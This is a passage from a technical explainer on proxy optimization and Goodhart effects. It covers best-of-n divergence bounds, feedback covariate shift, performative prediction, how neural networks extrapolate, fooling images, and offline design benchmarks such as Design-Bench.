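and averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Now take a proxy whose scores follow a standard normal distribution and whose root-mean-square error is again 0.1:

| Draws (n) | KL | 1 + χ² | Expected score of the winner | Largest possible average error | Lowest expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 2.51 | 0.71 | 1.80 |
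| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 | −3.22 |

The last column is the expected score minus the error bound, which is the minimum expected goal value that the inequality guarantees. This minimum is highest at about 100 draws and falls below the population average of roughly zero at about 2,400. At 10,000 draws, the inequality no longer guarantees an above-average result, although KL has risen only from 3.6 at 100 draws to 8.2. The expected score grows very slowly with the number of draws, n, while the error bound grows almost in proportion to √n.

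These figures are worst cases, not forecasts. The error reaches the bound only if it is proportional to the density ratio. With 100 draws, this requires a proxy whose error is below 0.01 for the lowest-scoring 95% of cases and rises to 1.4 at the very top. Such proxies are possible, but the worst proxy is different for each value of n. With 10,000 draws, the worst proxy for 100 draws would have an average error of only 1.4, below the bound of 7.07.

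Ordinary noise does far less damage. If the error of 0.1 is normally distributed and independent of the goal, the proxy overestimates the highest-scoring of 10,000 cases by 0.04 on average.

The same inequality also gives an upper bound on the winner's expected score, which we can check against the known value. For n draws the bound is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists among several inaccurate upper bounds. For 100 draws, the bound is 7.0 and the true value is 2.51. For 10,000 draws, they are 70.7 and 3.85.

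We can get a much better guarantee if we know that large errors are rare enough. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) discusses a bound for quantities whose tails are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Optimization can shift the average of such a quantity by at most σ√(2KL). For an error that averages zero and has a σ of 0.1, the average after 10,000 draws is at most 0.41. A modest KL is reassuring when the error has thin tails, but the marking program's error has thicker ones, and a check of 1,000 essays would probably not reveal them.

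The formulas for best-of-n assume that no two cases have the same score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more outputs can at most double the frequency of the better one, so KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. Searching harder creates new risks only if there are rarer cases left to find. Here there are none, so 1 + χ² never exceeds 2, and the average error is at most 1.4 times the original root-mean-square error.

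At the other extreme, an optimizer may produce cases that never occur under the reference distribution. A contestant who knows the program's quirk can write an essay unlike any in the population. The density ratio and χ² are then both infinite, so no level of average accuracy guarantees anything about the result.

### Low average error can still mean high regret

The organizers care about how good the winning essay is compared with what they could have had. The shortfall is called *regret*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated limits on regret for a language model whose answers a reward model scores. They compare the expected quality of the selected answer with that of some better way of answering. If we leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the reward scale, the regret of best-of-n is at most

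C/n + ε√n.

C equals 1 + χ² for the better way of answering, so it measures how rare good answers are among the model's ordinary ones. As n grows, the first term falls because a larger set of draws is more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because it is also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

Huang and colleagues show that a tighter proof could not remove the second term. For any small ε, there are goals and proxies for which the regret of best-of-n grows like ε√n, even when good answers are fairly common.

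They also prove a limit that applies to every method of selecting answers with an imperfect reward model. Whatever the method, there is some goal and some proxy with root-mean-square error ε for which the regret is at least

¼ × ε√C.

If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the method could do 0.25 worse than the better way of answering, which is two and a half times the original error. No method can rule this out from the average error alone, because two goals can agree on nearly all ordinary answers but differ on the rare good ones.

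These theorems show that bad combinations of goal and proxy exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Huang and colleagues consider such combinations a serious concern because it may be impossible to know after how many draws further search does harm, especially for each individual prompt. Some methods therefore penalize KL or χ² divergence during optimization.

### Feedback covariate shift

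Many distribution shifts are not caused by optimization. A hospital might train a model to predict patients' recovery times and then use it at a new clinic in a town with older residents. If age affects recovery the same way there, this is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *feedback covariate shift* for a change of inputs that depends on the training data. In its main example, an engineer wants to design a protein that glows brightly. She measures the brightness of a random sample of proteins and trains a model on the results. The model then determines which new proteins she is likely to propose. The relation between a protein and its brightness stays the same, but she would have proposed different proteins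 if her measurements had come out differently.

That dependence matters because measurements contain noise. Suppose two proteins are equally bright, but the engineer measures one as brighter than it is. The model will tend to overrate that protein and others like it, so she will tend to propose more of them. If she had measured it as dimmer than it is, she would probably have looked elsewhere. Her errors therefore don't cancel out among the designs the way they would in a fresh random sample.

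More generally, optimization shifts the cases towards ones the proxy overrates. Between two equally good cases, the optimizer picks the one the proxy overrates more. The hospital's model might be too optimistic or too pessimistic about older patients, but nobody chose those patients for having optimistic predictions.

Suppose each essay in a contest receives a mark equal to its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the organizers start accepting essays from older students, and the error is unrelated to age, the average error stays at zero. If they pick the essay with the highest mark, its error averages 1.1 standard deviations with 10 entries and 2.7 with 10,000. In both cases, error makes up half of the winner's expected mark.

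The overestimate is only a tendency, since a proxy can also underestimate everything at the top of its range. For example, the line fitted to the number of Target stores predicted too few stores in 2008. Anyone using a proxy like that to choose the largest value would get more than it predicted.

A shift caused by optimization also grows as the search gets larger. Best-of-n moves further into the tail with every increase in n, whereas the hospital's new patients are older by a fixed amount. A proxy's good record at one level of search is therefore weak evidence that it will work at a higher level. In 100 essay contests with 100 entries each, an overrated essay would win about once, and the organizers might dismiss it as a fluke. In a single contest with 10,000 entries, such an essay would probably win.

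Fannjiang and colleagues tested how uncertainty grows with the search on a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins. Other researchers had measured every protein in the set, so the true brightness of any design was available. They trained models on 96 to 384 of the proteins and selected designs with probability proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness).

At λ = 0, selection is random. At λ = 6, one extra unit of predicted brightness makes a protein about 400 times as likely to be selected. For each design, they calculated a range meant to contain its true brightness at least 90% of the time, using density ratios to allow for the shift. The ranges widened as λ increased. With λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training proteins, many covered every brightness in the set, so the model provided almost no information about those designs.

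They ran a second test on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, with over 7 million training sequences. The share of designs for which they could not give a finite range was close to zero up to λ = 4, but exceeded 17% at λ = 7.

The tests show that the harder an engineer searches for a high prediction, the less reason she has to trust it, even with millions of training examples. Neither test shows that optimization made the designs worse, and in the virus experiment the designs' average true quality kept rising with λ.

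### Performative prediction

Using a proxy can also change the relation between input and outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on that distribution:

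PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on it. The model appears twice in the formula because it both makes the predictions and affects what happens.

We can restate a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues in terms of loans. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of safe applicants and 30% of risky ones repay. The bank trains a model on these records and uses its predictions to set interest rates. Suppose each percentage point that a prediction lies above or below 50% raises or lowers actual repayment by 0.2 points from its original rate. Repayment among risky applicants then falls to 26%. The bank retrains on the new records and predicts 26%, after which repayment falls to 25.2%. With further retraining, it settles at 25%, where the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model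 *performatively stable*.

The model with the lowest performative risk differs from the stable model. It predicts that 17% of risky applicants and 83% of safe ones will repay, but 23% and 77% actually do. Although its predicted percentages are further from the actual rates than the stable model's, its average squared error on individual loans is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because repayment is easier to predict when the groups' repayment rates are further apart. A bank that optimized only for this measure of accuracy would therefore push more risky applicants into default. In their review *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which improves predictions of the existing pattern, from *steering*, which changes the pattern.

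*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law. The loan example supports this, because the stable model exactly predicts the repayment rates it produces, so it hasn't failed as a proxy for them. Those rates could still be bad for the bank or its customers.

Performative effects undermine the error bound, which assumes that a given case has the same error before and after optimization. If the bank's decisions change how likely an applicant is to repay, the old records no longer give the right error even for familiar kinds of applicants. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that this makes it hard to use historical data to predict outcomes under a future model.

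Whether the relation between a proxy and the goal has changed can depend on how fully we describe each case. If we record only the HbA1c of diabetes patients, setting a target for HbA1c changes the relation between HbA1c and survival. If we also record how severe each patient's diabetes is and which drugs they take, that relation may stay the same while only the mix of patients changes. We can then estimate the target's harm from old records, but only if they include enough heavily medicated patients with severe diabetes.

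## What a learned model predicts far from its training data

A *learned proxy* is a proxy fitted to data. It produces a prediction for any case an optimizer reaches, including cases unlike anything in the data. Predictions for those cases depend heavily on the type of model, because each type extrapolates differently.

### How four types of model continue

The farmer has tried 0 to 2 sacks of fertilizer and wants a prediction for 20 sacks, where the true gain is 0. A linear model extends its line and predicts a gain of 18 tonnes.

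A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many decision trees. Each tree cuts the range of doses into intervals and predicts the average gain of the training fields in each interval. The last interval has no upper end, so the ensemble predicts the same gain for 20 sacks as for 2, about 1.8 tonnes.

A Gaussian process treats the gains at all doses as jointly normal. Gains at similar doses are strongly correlated, and under the usual settings gains at very different doses are almost uncorrelated. The farmer also chooses a prior mean and standard deviation, which describe what she expects before measuring anything. The doses she tested are too far from 20 sacks to affect the prediction there, so the prediction and its uncertainty return to their prior values. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the model predicts 0 ± 10 tonnes (two standard deviations). This is correct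 at 20 sacks only because she happened to choose the right prior mean. At 30 sacks the prediction is the same, but the true gain of −15 lies outside the interval.

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network with one layer of these units, each unit switches on or off at most once along a straight path. After the last switch, the network's output is a sum of straight lines, so it is straight too. The output of a deeper network also eventually becomes a straight line along such a path. If the farmer's network kept the slope that the true curve has at 2 sacks, it would predict about 16 tonnes at 20 sacks.

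Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a trained network's predictions usually become nearly linear close to the training data. They fitted lines to predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin, and R² was always above 0.99. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

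A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true relation is also nearly straight along each outward direction. In the paper's experiments, networks failed on quadratic functions like the farmer's. Even when the relation is linear, the training data must cover every direction. Errors were much larger when one input never varied during training, or when the inputs took only negative values. If every camel in the training photos stands in a desert, for example, a network may misidentify camels in other places.

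Building known structure into a model can help it extrapolate. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, can learn to find shortest paths on larger graphs than it trained on if its design already includes the step of taking a minimum. The model then only has to learn the rest of the task, which is linear. This only works when the designer knows which nonlinear step to include.

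### High confidence and average guesses

When a classifier's scores change linearly with distance from the origin, it can become more confident as inputs move farther out. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that depend on the differences between them. Suppose there are two classes, with scores of 1.2t and t at distance t from the origin. The difference is 0.2t, so the first class has a probability of 55% at t = 1, 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50.

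*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the network, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%. In a network built from radial basis functions, by contrast, each unit responds only near one training example, so all the scores approach zero far from the data and every class becomes about equally likely.

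The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped it to the valid pixel range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, across eight datasets of images and text, the networks' predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a model trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average of the training values.

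Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to certain patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. One exception was a network that predicted people's ages from photos. Speckled noise pushed its predictions away from the average and towards higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

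Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs of ordinary size, such as rotated digits, blurred faces and sketches, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces two class scores that differ by only 0.05, so the probabilities are 51% and 49%. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the image by 200 also multiplies the difference by 200, which raises the 51% to 99.995%. The drift that Kang and colleagues found is also only a tendency, and an optimizer searches for inputs that are exceptions to it.

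### Why search finds worse errors than a random test

A model that predicts the average for most unfamiliar inputs would look safe in a random test. But an optimizer has no reason to choose those inputs, because it wants high predictions. Hein and colleagues measured the difference by starting from noise images and searching nearby for ones that raised the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 30% of its range. The table gives the average confidence in the top class:

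| Training data | Real test images | Random noise | Noise after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

On MNIST, a real digit received higher confidence than a random noise image 99.8% of the time, but only 3.1% of the time after the search. Training the networks to give low confidence to random noise solved the problem on MNIST but not on the other datasets. On SVHN, this training cut the average confidence on noise to 10%, but a new search raised it to 94.6%.

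Search is so effective partly because images have many dimensions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size, and every input changes by the same small amount. If each input goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √d times the effect of one change. If every change is in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by d times that effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the chosen changes have about 388 times the effect of random ones.

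Training data also leave a model unconstrained in many directions. Suppose the farmer's model has an input for salt, but none of her fields has ever received any. Her data can't determine the weight on salt, so training may leave it at its random starting value. If that value is positive, an optimizer will recommend as much salt as possible. The chance of a positive weight might be one in two for a single input like this, but with a thousand of them, at least one weight is almost certain to be positive. Penalizing large weights during training would reduce the problem.

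*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for small networks. If the training data vary in only a few directions, the network's output remains highly sensitive to changes in the other directions, and the sensitivity is greater when the data vary in fewer directions. High sensitivity makes it more likely, though not certain, that a small change will cause a large error. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that even untrained networks are vulnerable. One step in the steepest direction, only about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to reverse the sign of the output. For the colour image, that is roughly a quarter of one percent.

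### Fooling images

The best-known demonstration is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm randomly altered an existing image and ran the result through the network. If the network assigned the new image higher confidence for any class than the image kept for that class, the new image replaced it.

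They described images in two ways. The direct version let every pixel change independently and produced something like television static. The indirect version used a small formula to calculate each pixel's colour from its position and produced regular patterns.

The static and the patterned images both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations on LeNet, a network trained on handwritten digits, though neither looked anything like digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. The static reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same confidence as for natural photos.

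The researchers had hoped to produce recognizable pictures, but they often got isolated features of the class. An image labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and one labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated a feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the model's confidence slightly. In ordinary photos, red stitching is good evidence of a baseball, but the search produced images with the stitching and no ball, as happens in extremal Goodhart.

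Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class didn't protect LeNet, even after 15 rounds. It helped AlexNet much more, cutting its median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Averaging the scores of three networks was only a partial defence, because images made to fool the average still reached a median confidence of 65.2%.

### Do newer and larger models still show the effect?

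Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on two later networks. With the original settings, patterned images reached a median confidence of 52% on ResNet-50 and 79% on ViT-B/16, compared with 91% on AlexNet. Images resembling static reached 95% on ViT-B/16, but only 29% on ResNet-50 and 26% on AlexNet. The researchers then tried a simpler search, which started with a black image, changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time and kept each change that raised the confidence. After 50,000 attempts per class, the medians for the two later networks were 98.0% and 99.6%, with less than 4% of the image altered. Retraining on fooling images barely helped against a search three times as long, but this was a weak test of that defence because they retrained only the final layer.

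*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that can be compared with those for other images or text. The search succeeded if the encoder matched a nearly blank image to a chosen target ahead of 999 others. It succeeded for 94.1% of targets with OpenCLIP, which compares images with text. With DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, it succeeded for 96.5% of targets on the smallest of the three sizes tested, 85.8% on the middle one and 72.5% on the largest. The same number of random changes did hardly better than chance.

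Larger DINOv3 models were therefore harder to fool, but every search was limited to 50,000 attempts, and a longer search might narrow the gap. The largest model tested has about 300 million parameters, far fewer than leading AI systems, so the trend may not continue at their scale. Compressing or cropping the images usually broke the match, and only 0.6% of those made for OpenCLIP worked on DINOv3. This protects a system only if an optimizer can't query its encoder or check its scores during the search.

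Tests that don't search for a model's failures can give more encouraging results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that error rates fall by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size. But that figure is an average over random perturbations, masks, corrupted images and changes of artistic style, so the test resembles Hein and colleagues' noise test more than their search. Better performance on these unfamiliar inputs doesn't show how a model will perform under optimization.

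A search can also start from real photos and remove what makes them recognizable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports altered photos on which the original network still scored 100%, while the accuracy of CLIP, a separate, more broadly trained model, fell to 33%. Adding equally strong random noise left CLIP at 61%. CLIP is only a stand-in for human viewers, but the comparison suggests that the search destroyed more content than the noise did.

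### Sampling and maximizing

Nguyen and colleagues attributed fooling images mainly to the fact that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. It divides all possible images among the labels, so the region it labels "baseball" can be far larger than the region that contains photos of baseballs. A *generative* model also learns p(x), the probability of the image itself, and could in principle reject fooling images as improbable. However, Hein and colleagues cite later evidence that generative models can give high probabilities even to images unlike their training data.

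Even a perfect p(x) gives very different results depending on how people use it. *Sampling* draws cases in proportion to their learned probability, while *maximizing* picks the most probable case. Suppose a weather model has correctly learned that each day of a 100-day season is dry with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A sampled season will have about 60 dry days, give or take 5. The most probable season has 100 dry days, because each dry day multiplies its probability by 0.6 and each wet day by only 0.4. Someone who maximized to find typical weather would therefore get a drought with a probability of less than 1 in 10^22.

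Errors in the model make the difference worse. Suppose there are 1,000 sensible designs for a bridge and one nonsensical one, and a model gives the nonsensical design a probability of 0.1% when it should be zero. Sampling from the model produces that design once in a thousand draws on average. In general, the probability of sampling a bad case from the model can exceed the true probability by at most the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of cases.

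Suppose another model has learned to score the same designs. It scores all the sensible ones correctly, between 0 and 1, but gives the nonsensical one 1.1 instead of 0. As with the essay-marking program, the average error is tiny, but maximizing the score picks the nonsensical design every time. Engineers who use a learned score to search for new proteins or machines face the same risk.

Sampling protects much less when it is combined with best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n samples. With 1,000 draws from the learned distribution of bridges, the nonsensical design would be chosen 63% of the time. Realistic faces from an image generator are usually samples too, so they are weak evidence about what an AI system would produce by maximizing a learned score for faces.

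## Designing proteins, molecules and machines against a learned score

An engineer who designs proteins, drugs or robots often has measurements of many past designs but can run only a few new tests. *Offline model-based optimization* is the search for better designs using only this fixed dataset. The engineer fits a *surrogate model* to the data to predict the value of any design, then searches for designs with high predictions. Finally, she has a small batch of them built and measured. A design's measured value is the goal G, and the surrogate's prediction is the proxy M.

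In an *online* search, she would also measure some designs along the way. If the surrogate's score for one of them was too high, she would refit the model with the measured result, having lost only one test to the mistake. In an offline search, she would not discover the mistake until the final test. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call it "objective hacking" when a search exploits such errors outside the training data. They note that online methods seek out designs with uncertain predictions, because measuring them is informative, while offline methods often avoid them.

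### Climbing the surrogate

The simplest search is *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly changes a design slightly in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

x_(t+1) = x_t + η∇M(x_t).

Here x_t is the design after t steps, ∇M gives the direction and steepness of the increase, and η controls the length of each step. The farmer's design is a single number, the sacks of fertilizer per field, and her fitted line M = 0.9x + 0.03 has a slope of 0.9 everywhere. If η is 1, each step adds 0.9 sacks. Suppose she starts from 2 sacks, the most she has ever tried:

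| Steps | Sacks | Predicted gain (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 11 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 29 | 26.1 | −13.1 |

The surrogate's prediction rises by 0.81 tonnes with every step, but the true gain peaks after about nine steps and then falls, so she can't tell from the surrogate when to stop.

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, tried gradient ascent on eight design problems. For most of them, they hid the best designs in the dataset from the surrogate. They started from the 128 best designs that remained, took 200 steps and evaluated the results. They scaled the scores so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best values in the full dataset, including the hidden designs. The table gives averages over eight runs for five of the problems:

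| Task | Best training design | Best of 128 after ascent | Median of 128 after ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (eight-letter DNA that binds to a protein) | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| TF Bind 10 (the same with ten letters) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Superconductor (critical temperature) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Ant (body shape of a running robot) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| D'Kitty (body shape of a walking robot) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

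On the Ant task, one of the 128 starting designs scored 0.57, but after 200 steps of gradient ascent the best design scored only about half that. The steps were meant to raise the predicted score, but they made the robots slower in simulation. Gradient ascent worked well on TF Bind 8, so optimizing a learned score can succeed even with no protection against its errors.

The number of optimization steps matters a great deal. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tracked the true value of the designs at each step. Plain gradient ascent did well when the number of steps was chosen by hand, but the designs soon got worse if it continued. An engineer working offline can't choose the number this way because she doesn't have the true values. Trabucco and colleagues used 200 steps throughout their benchmark and left choosing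 a number from the data alone to future work.

A simple improvement is to train five surrogates and optimize the lowest of their five predictions, which raised the best Ant score from 0.29 to 0.48. This helps when errors differ between surrogates. For example, if each surrogate has a random weight on salt, the lowest prediction keeps rising with salt only if all five weights are positive, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Errors that all five share remain, so five straight lines fitted to the farmer's data would still lead to too much fertilizer.

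### Lowering the predictions that ascent finds

*Conservative objective models*, the method in the 2021 paper, train the surrogate to give low predictions in the places where gradient ascent would take it. Training repeats two steps:

1. Start from designs in the dataset and run T steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
2. Adjust the surrogate to fit the measured values, while lowering its predictions for the designs that ascent found and raising them for the designs in the dataset.

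The second step reduces the quantity

½E_data[(M(x) − y)²] + α(E_found[M(x)] − E_data[M(x)]),

where y is a design's measured value and α is the strength of the correction. After training, the engineer runs T steps of ascent from the best design in the dataset.

For the farmer's straight line, we can calculate the result exactly. If T is 30 and η is 1, the correction reduces the slope from 0.9 to 0.9/(1 + 90α):

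| α | Slope | Sacks after 30 steps | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 29 | 26.1 | −13.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

With α = 0.1, the surrogate underrates the field it recommends, and the farmer gains twice as much as from her best field so far. With α = 1, she hardly moves beyond the range of her data. The choice of α therefore matters, but she would need the last column to choose well. The protection also depends on stopping the search early enough. If she ran 200 steps on the surrogate with α = 0.1, she would reach 20 sacks, with a predicted gain of 2.6 tonnes and a true gain of zero. Trabucco and colleagues accordingly used 50 steps both in training and in the final search.

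They proved that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs that ascent finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true value changes at a limited rate as the design changes, and it uses a simplified theory of how neural networks train. Because the guarantee is about an average, the surrogate can still overrate individual designs. In practice, they set α automatically by capping the difference between the average predictions for found designs and training designs, with one cap for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. Setting α this way doesn't ensure that it is as large as the proof requires.

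Other methods correct the surrogate or restrict the search differently. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) penalizes surrogates whose predictions change a lot when their parameters change slightly. A surrogate that is insensitive to such changes must be close to the true relation, provided that the network can represent that relation and training has already brought its parameters near the right ones. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, add a second model, called a critic, to keep the search in regions where the surrogate is reliable.

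### Searching among plausible designs

*Conditioning by adaptive sampling*, or CbAS, uses a generative model to keep the search among designs that resemble the data. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, introduced the method. It begins with a model p₀ of the designs in the dataset. At round t, it samples designs from the current generative model p_t and gives each one the weight

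p₀(x)/p_t(x) × P(value of x ≥ threshold).

The first factor corrects for the sampler's drift away from the data. If the sampler now produces a design ten times as often as p₀ would, this factor divides the design's weight by ten. The second factor is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the design meets the current threshold. The method then fits the next generative model to the weighted samples, raises the threshold and repeats.

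In effect, CbAS aims to sample from p₀ with the low-scoring designs removed. This works only if p₀ gives bad designs a low enough probability. In the bridge example, p₀ would give the nonsensical design a probability of 0.1%, and the surrogate would give it the highest score. If the 1,000 sensible designs are equally likely and the ten best pass the threshold, about 9% of samples will be nonsensical. If only one sensible design passes, about half will be. A higher threshold therefore requires a more accurate generative model as well as a more accurate surrogate.

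Ordinary CbAS keeps the same surrogate as the search moves away from most of the surrogate's training data. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020), by Fannjiang and Listgarten, proposes refitting the surrogate at each round, with each training example weighted by the density ratio p_t(x)/p₀(x), so that examples resembling the current candidates count most. This assumes that the relation between a design and its value stays the same and that the two generative models used to compute the ratio estimate probabilities well. Reweighting adjusts for the new mix of designs but doesn't remove feedback covariate shift, because the same noisy measurements still guide the search.

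If the farmer's search moves towards high doses, autofocusing gives most weight to her fields with almost 2 sacks. The fitted slope falls from 0.9 to about 0.8, which is the true slope at that dose. The predicted gain from 20 sacks falls from 18 tonnes to about 16, still far from the true gain of zero. Reweighting can make better use of the fields she has, but it adds no information about doses she never tried.

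Reweighting also makes the data less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is to divide the actual number by 1 + χ², the average squared density ratio. For a shift as large as that from best-of-100, 1 + χ² is about 50, so 1,000 examples are equivalent to only about 20. A surrogate fitted to so few effective examples will be noisy, and an optimizer can exploit that noise too.

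### How the corrections compare

The next table gives the *Design-Bench* scores for the best of 128 designs. It adds the Hopper task, in which a design is the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot. CMA-ES is an older evolutionary method that repeatedly samples designs and shifts its sampling towards those with the highest predictions.

| Method | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Superconductor | Ant | D'Kitty | Hopper |
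|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Ascent on the lowest of five | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| CbAS | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Autofocused CbAS | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| CMA-ES | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

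Conservative objective models did best on three of these six tasks and had no disastrous result. Autofocusing helped CbAS slightly on the two robot-body tasks, but CbAS did better without it on the benchmark's other six. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. CMA-ES has the highest Ant score, but its standard deviation across runs is 0.73 and its median design scores below zero, so it would be a poor way to choose a robot if only one could be built.

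In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues reported that conservative objective models averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, 16% more than the next-best method. Most of that lead comes from one task, Hopper, where scores can go well above 1. Without Hopper, the conservative models average about 0.81 by their figures, compared with 0.80 for the runner-up, a generative method called model inversion networks. The evidence that conservative training prevents bad failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generally finds better designs.

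### Generating designs for a requested score

Model inversion networks learn to produce a design from a score, the reverse of a surrogate. More generally, Kim and colleagues describe offline optimization as sampling from

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x),

where y is the score the engineer wants. The first factor on the right is how plausible the design is, and the second is how likely a design like that is to achieve the score. Inverse methods learn the left-hand side directly, while others learn the two factors on the right and combine them.

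Inverse methods still have to extrapolate. The farmer has never gained more than 1.8 tonnes from fertilizer. If she inverts her line and requests 5 tonnes, it gives about 5.5 sacks, which actually add 4.0 tonnes. If she requests 18 tonnes, it gives about 20 sacks, which add nothing. The extreme input is now the requested score instead of the dose.

Newer methods learn from whole sequences of designs. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, motivate this approach with earlier results on what a surrogate's average accuracy can guarantee. Offline search can fail even on *convex* functions, whose bowl shape normally makes the minimum easy to find. Balkanski and Singer constructed a family of convex functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a model can learn to predict accurately on average from a manageable number of examples. But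 with that many examples, no method can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on a detail that has little effect on most values, so the examples are unlikely to reveal it.

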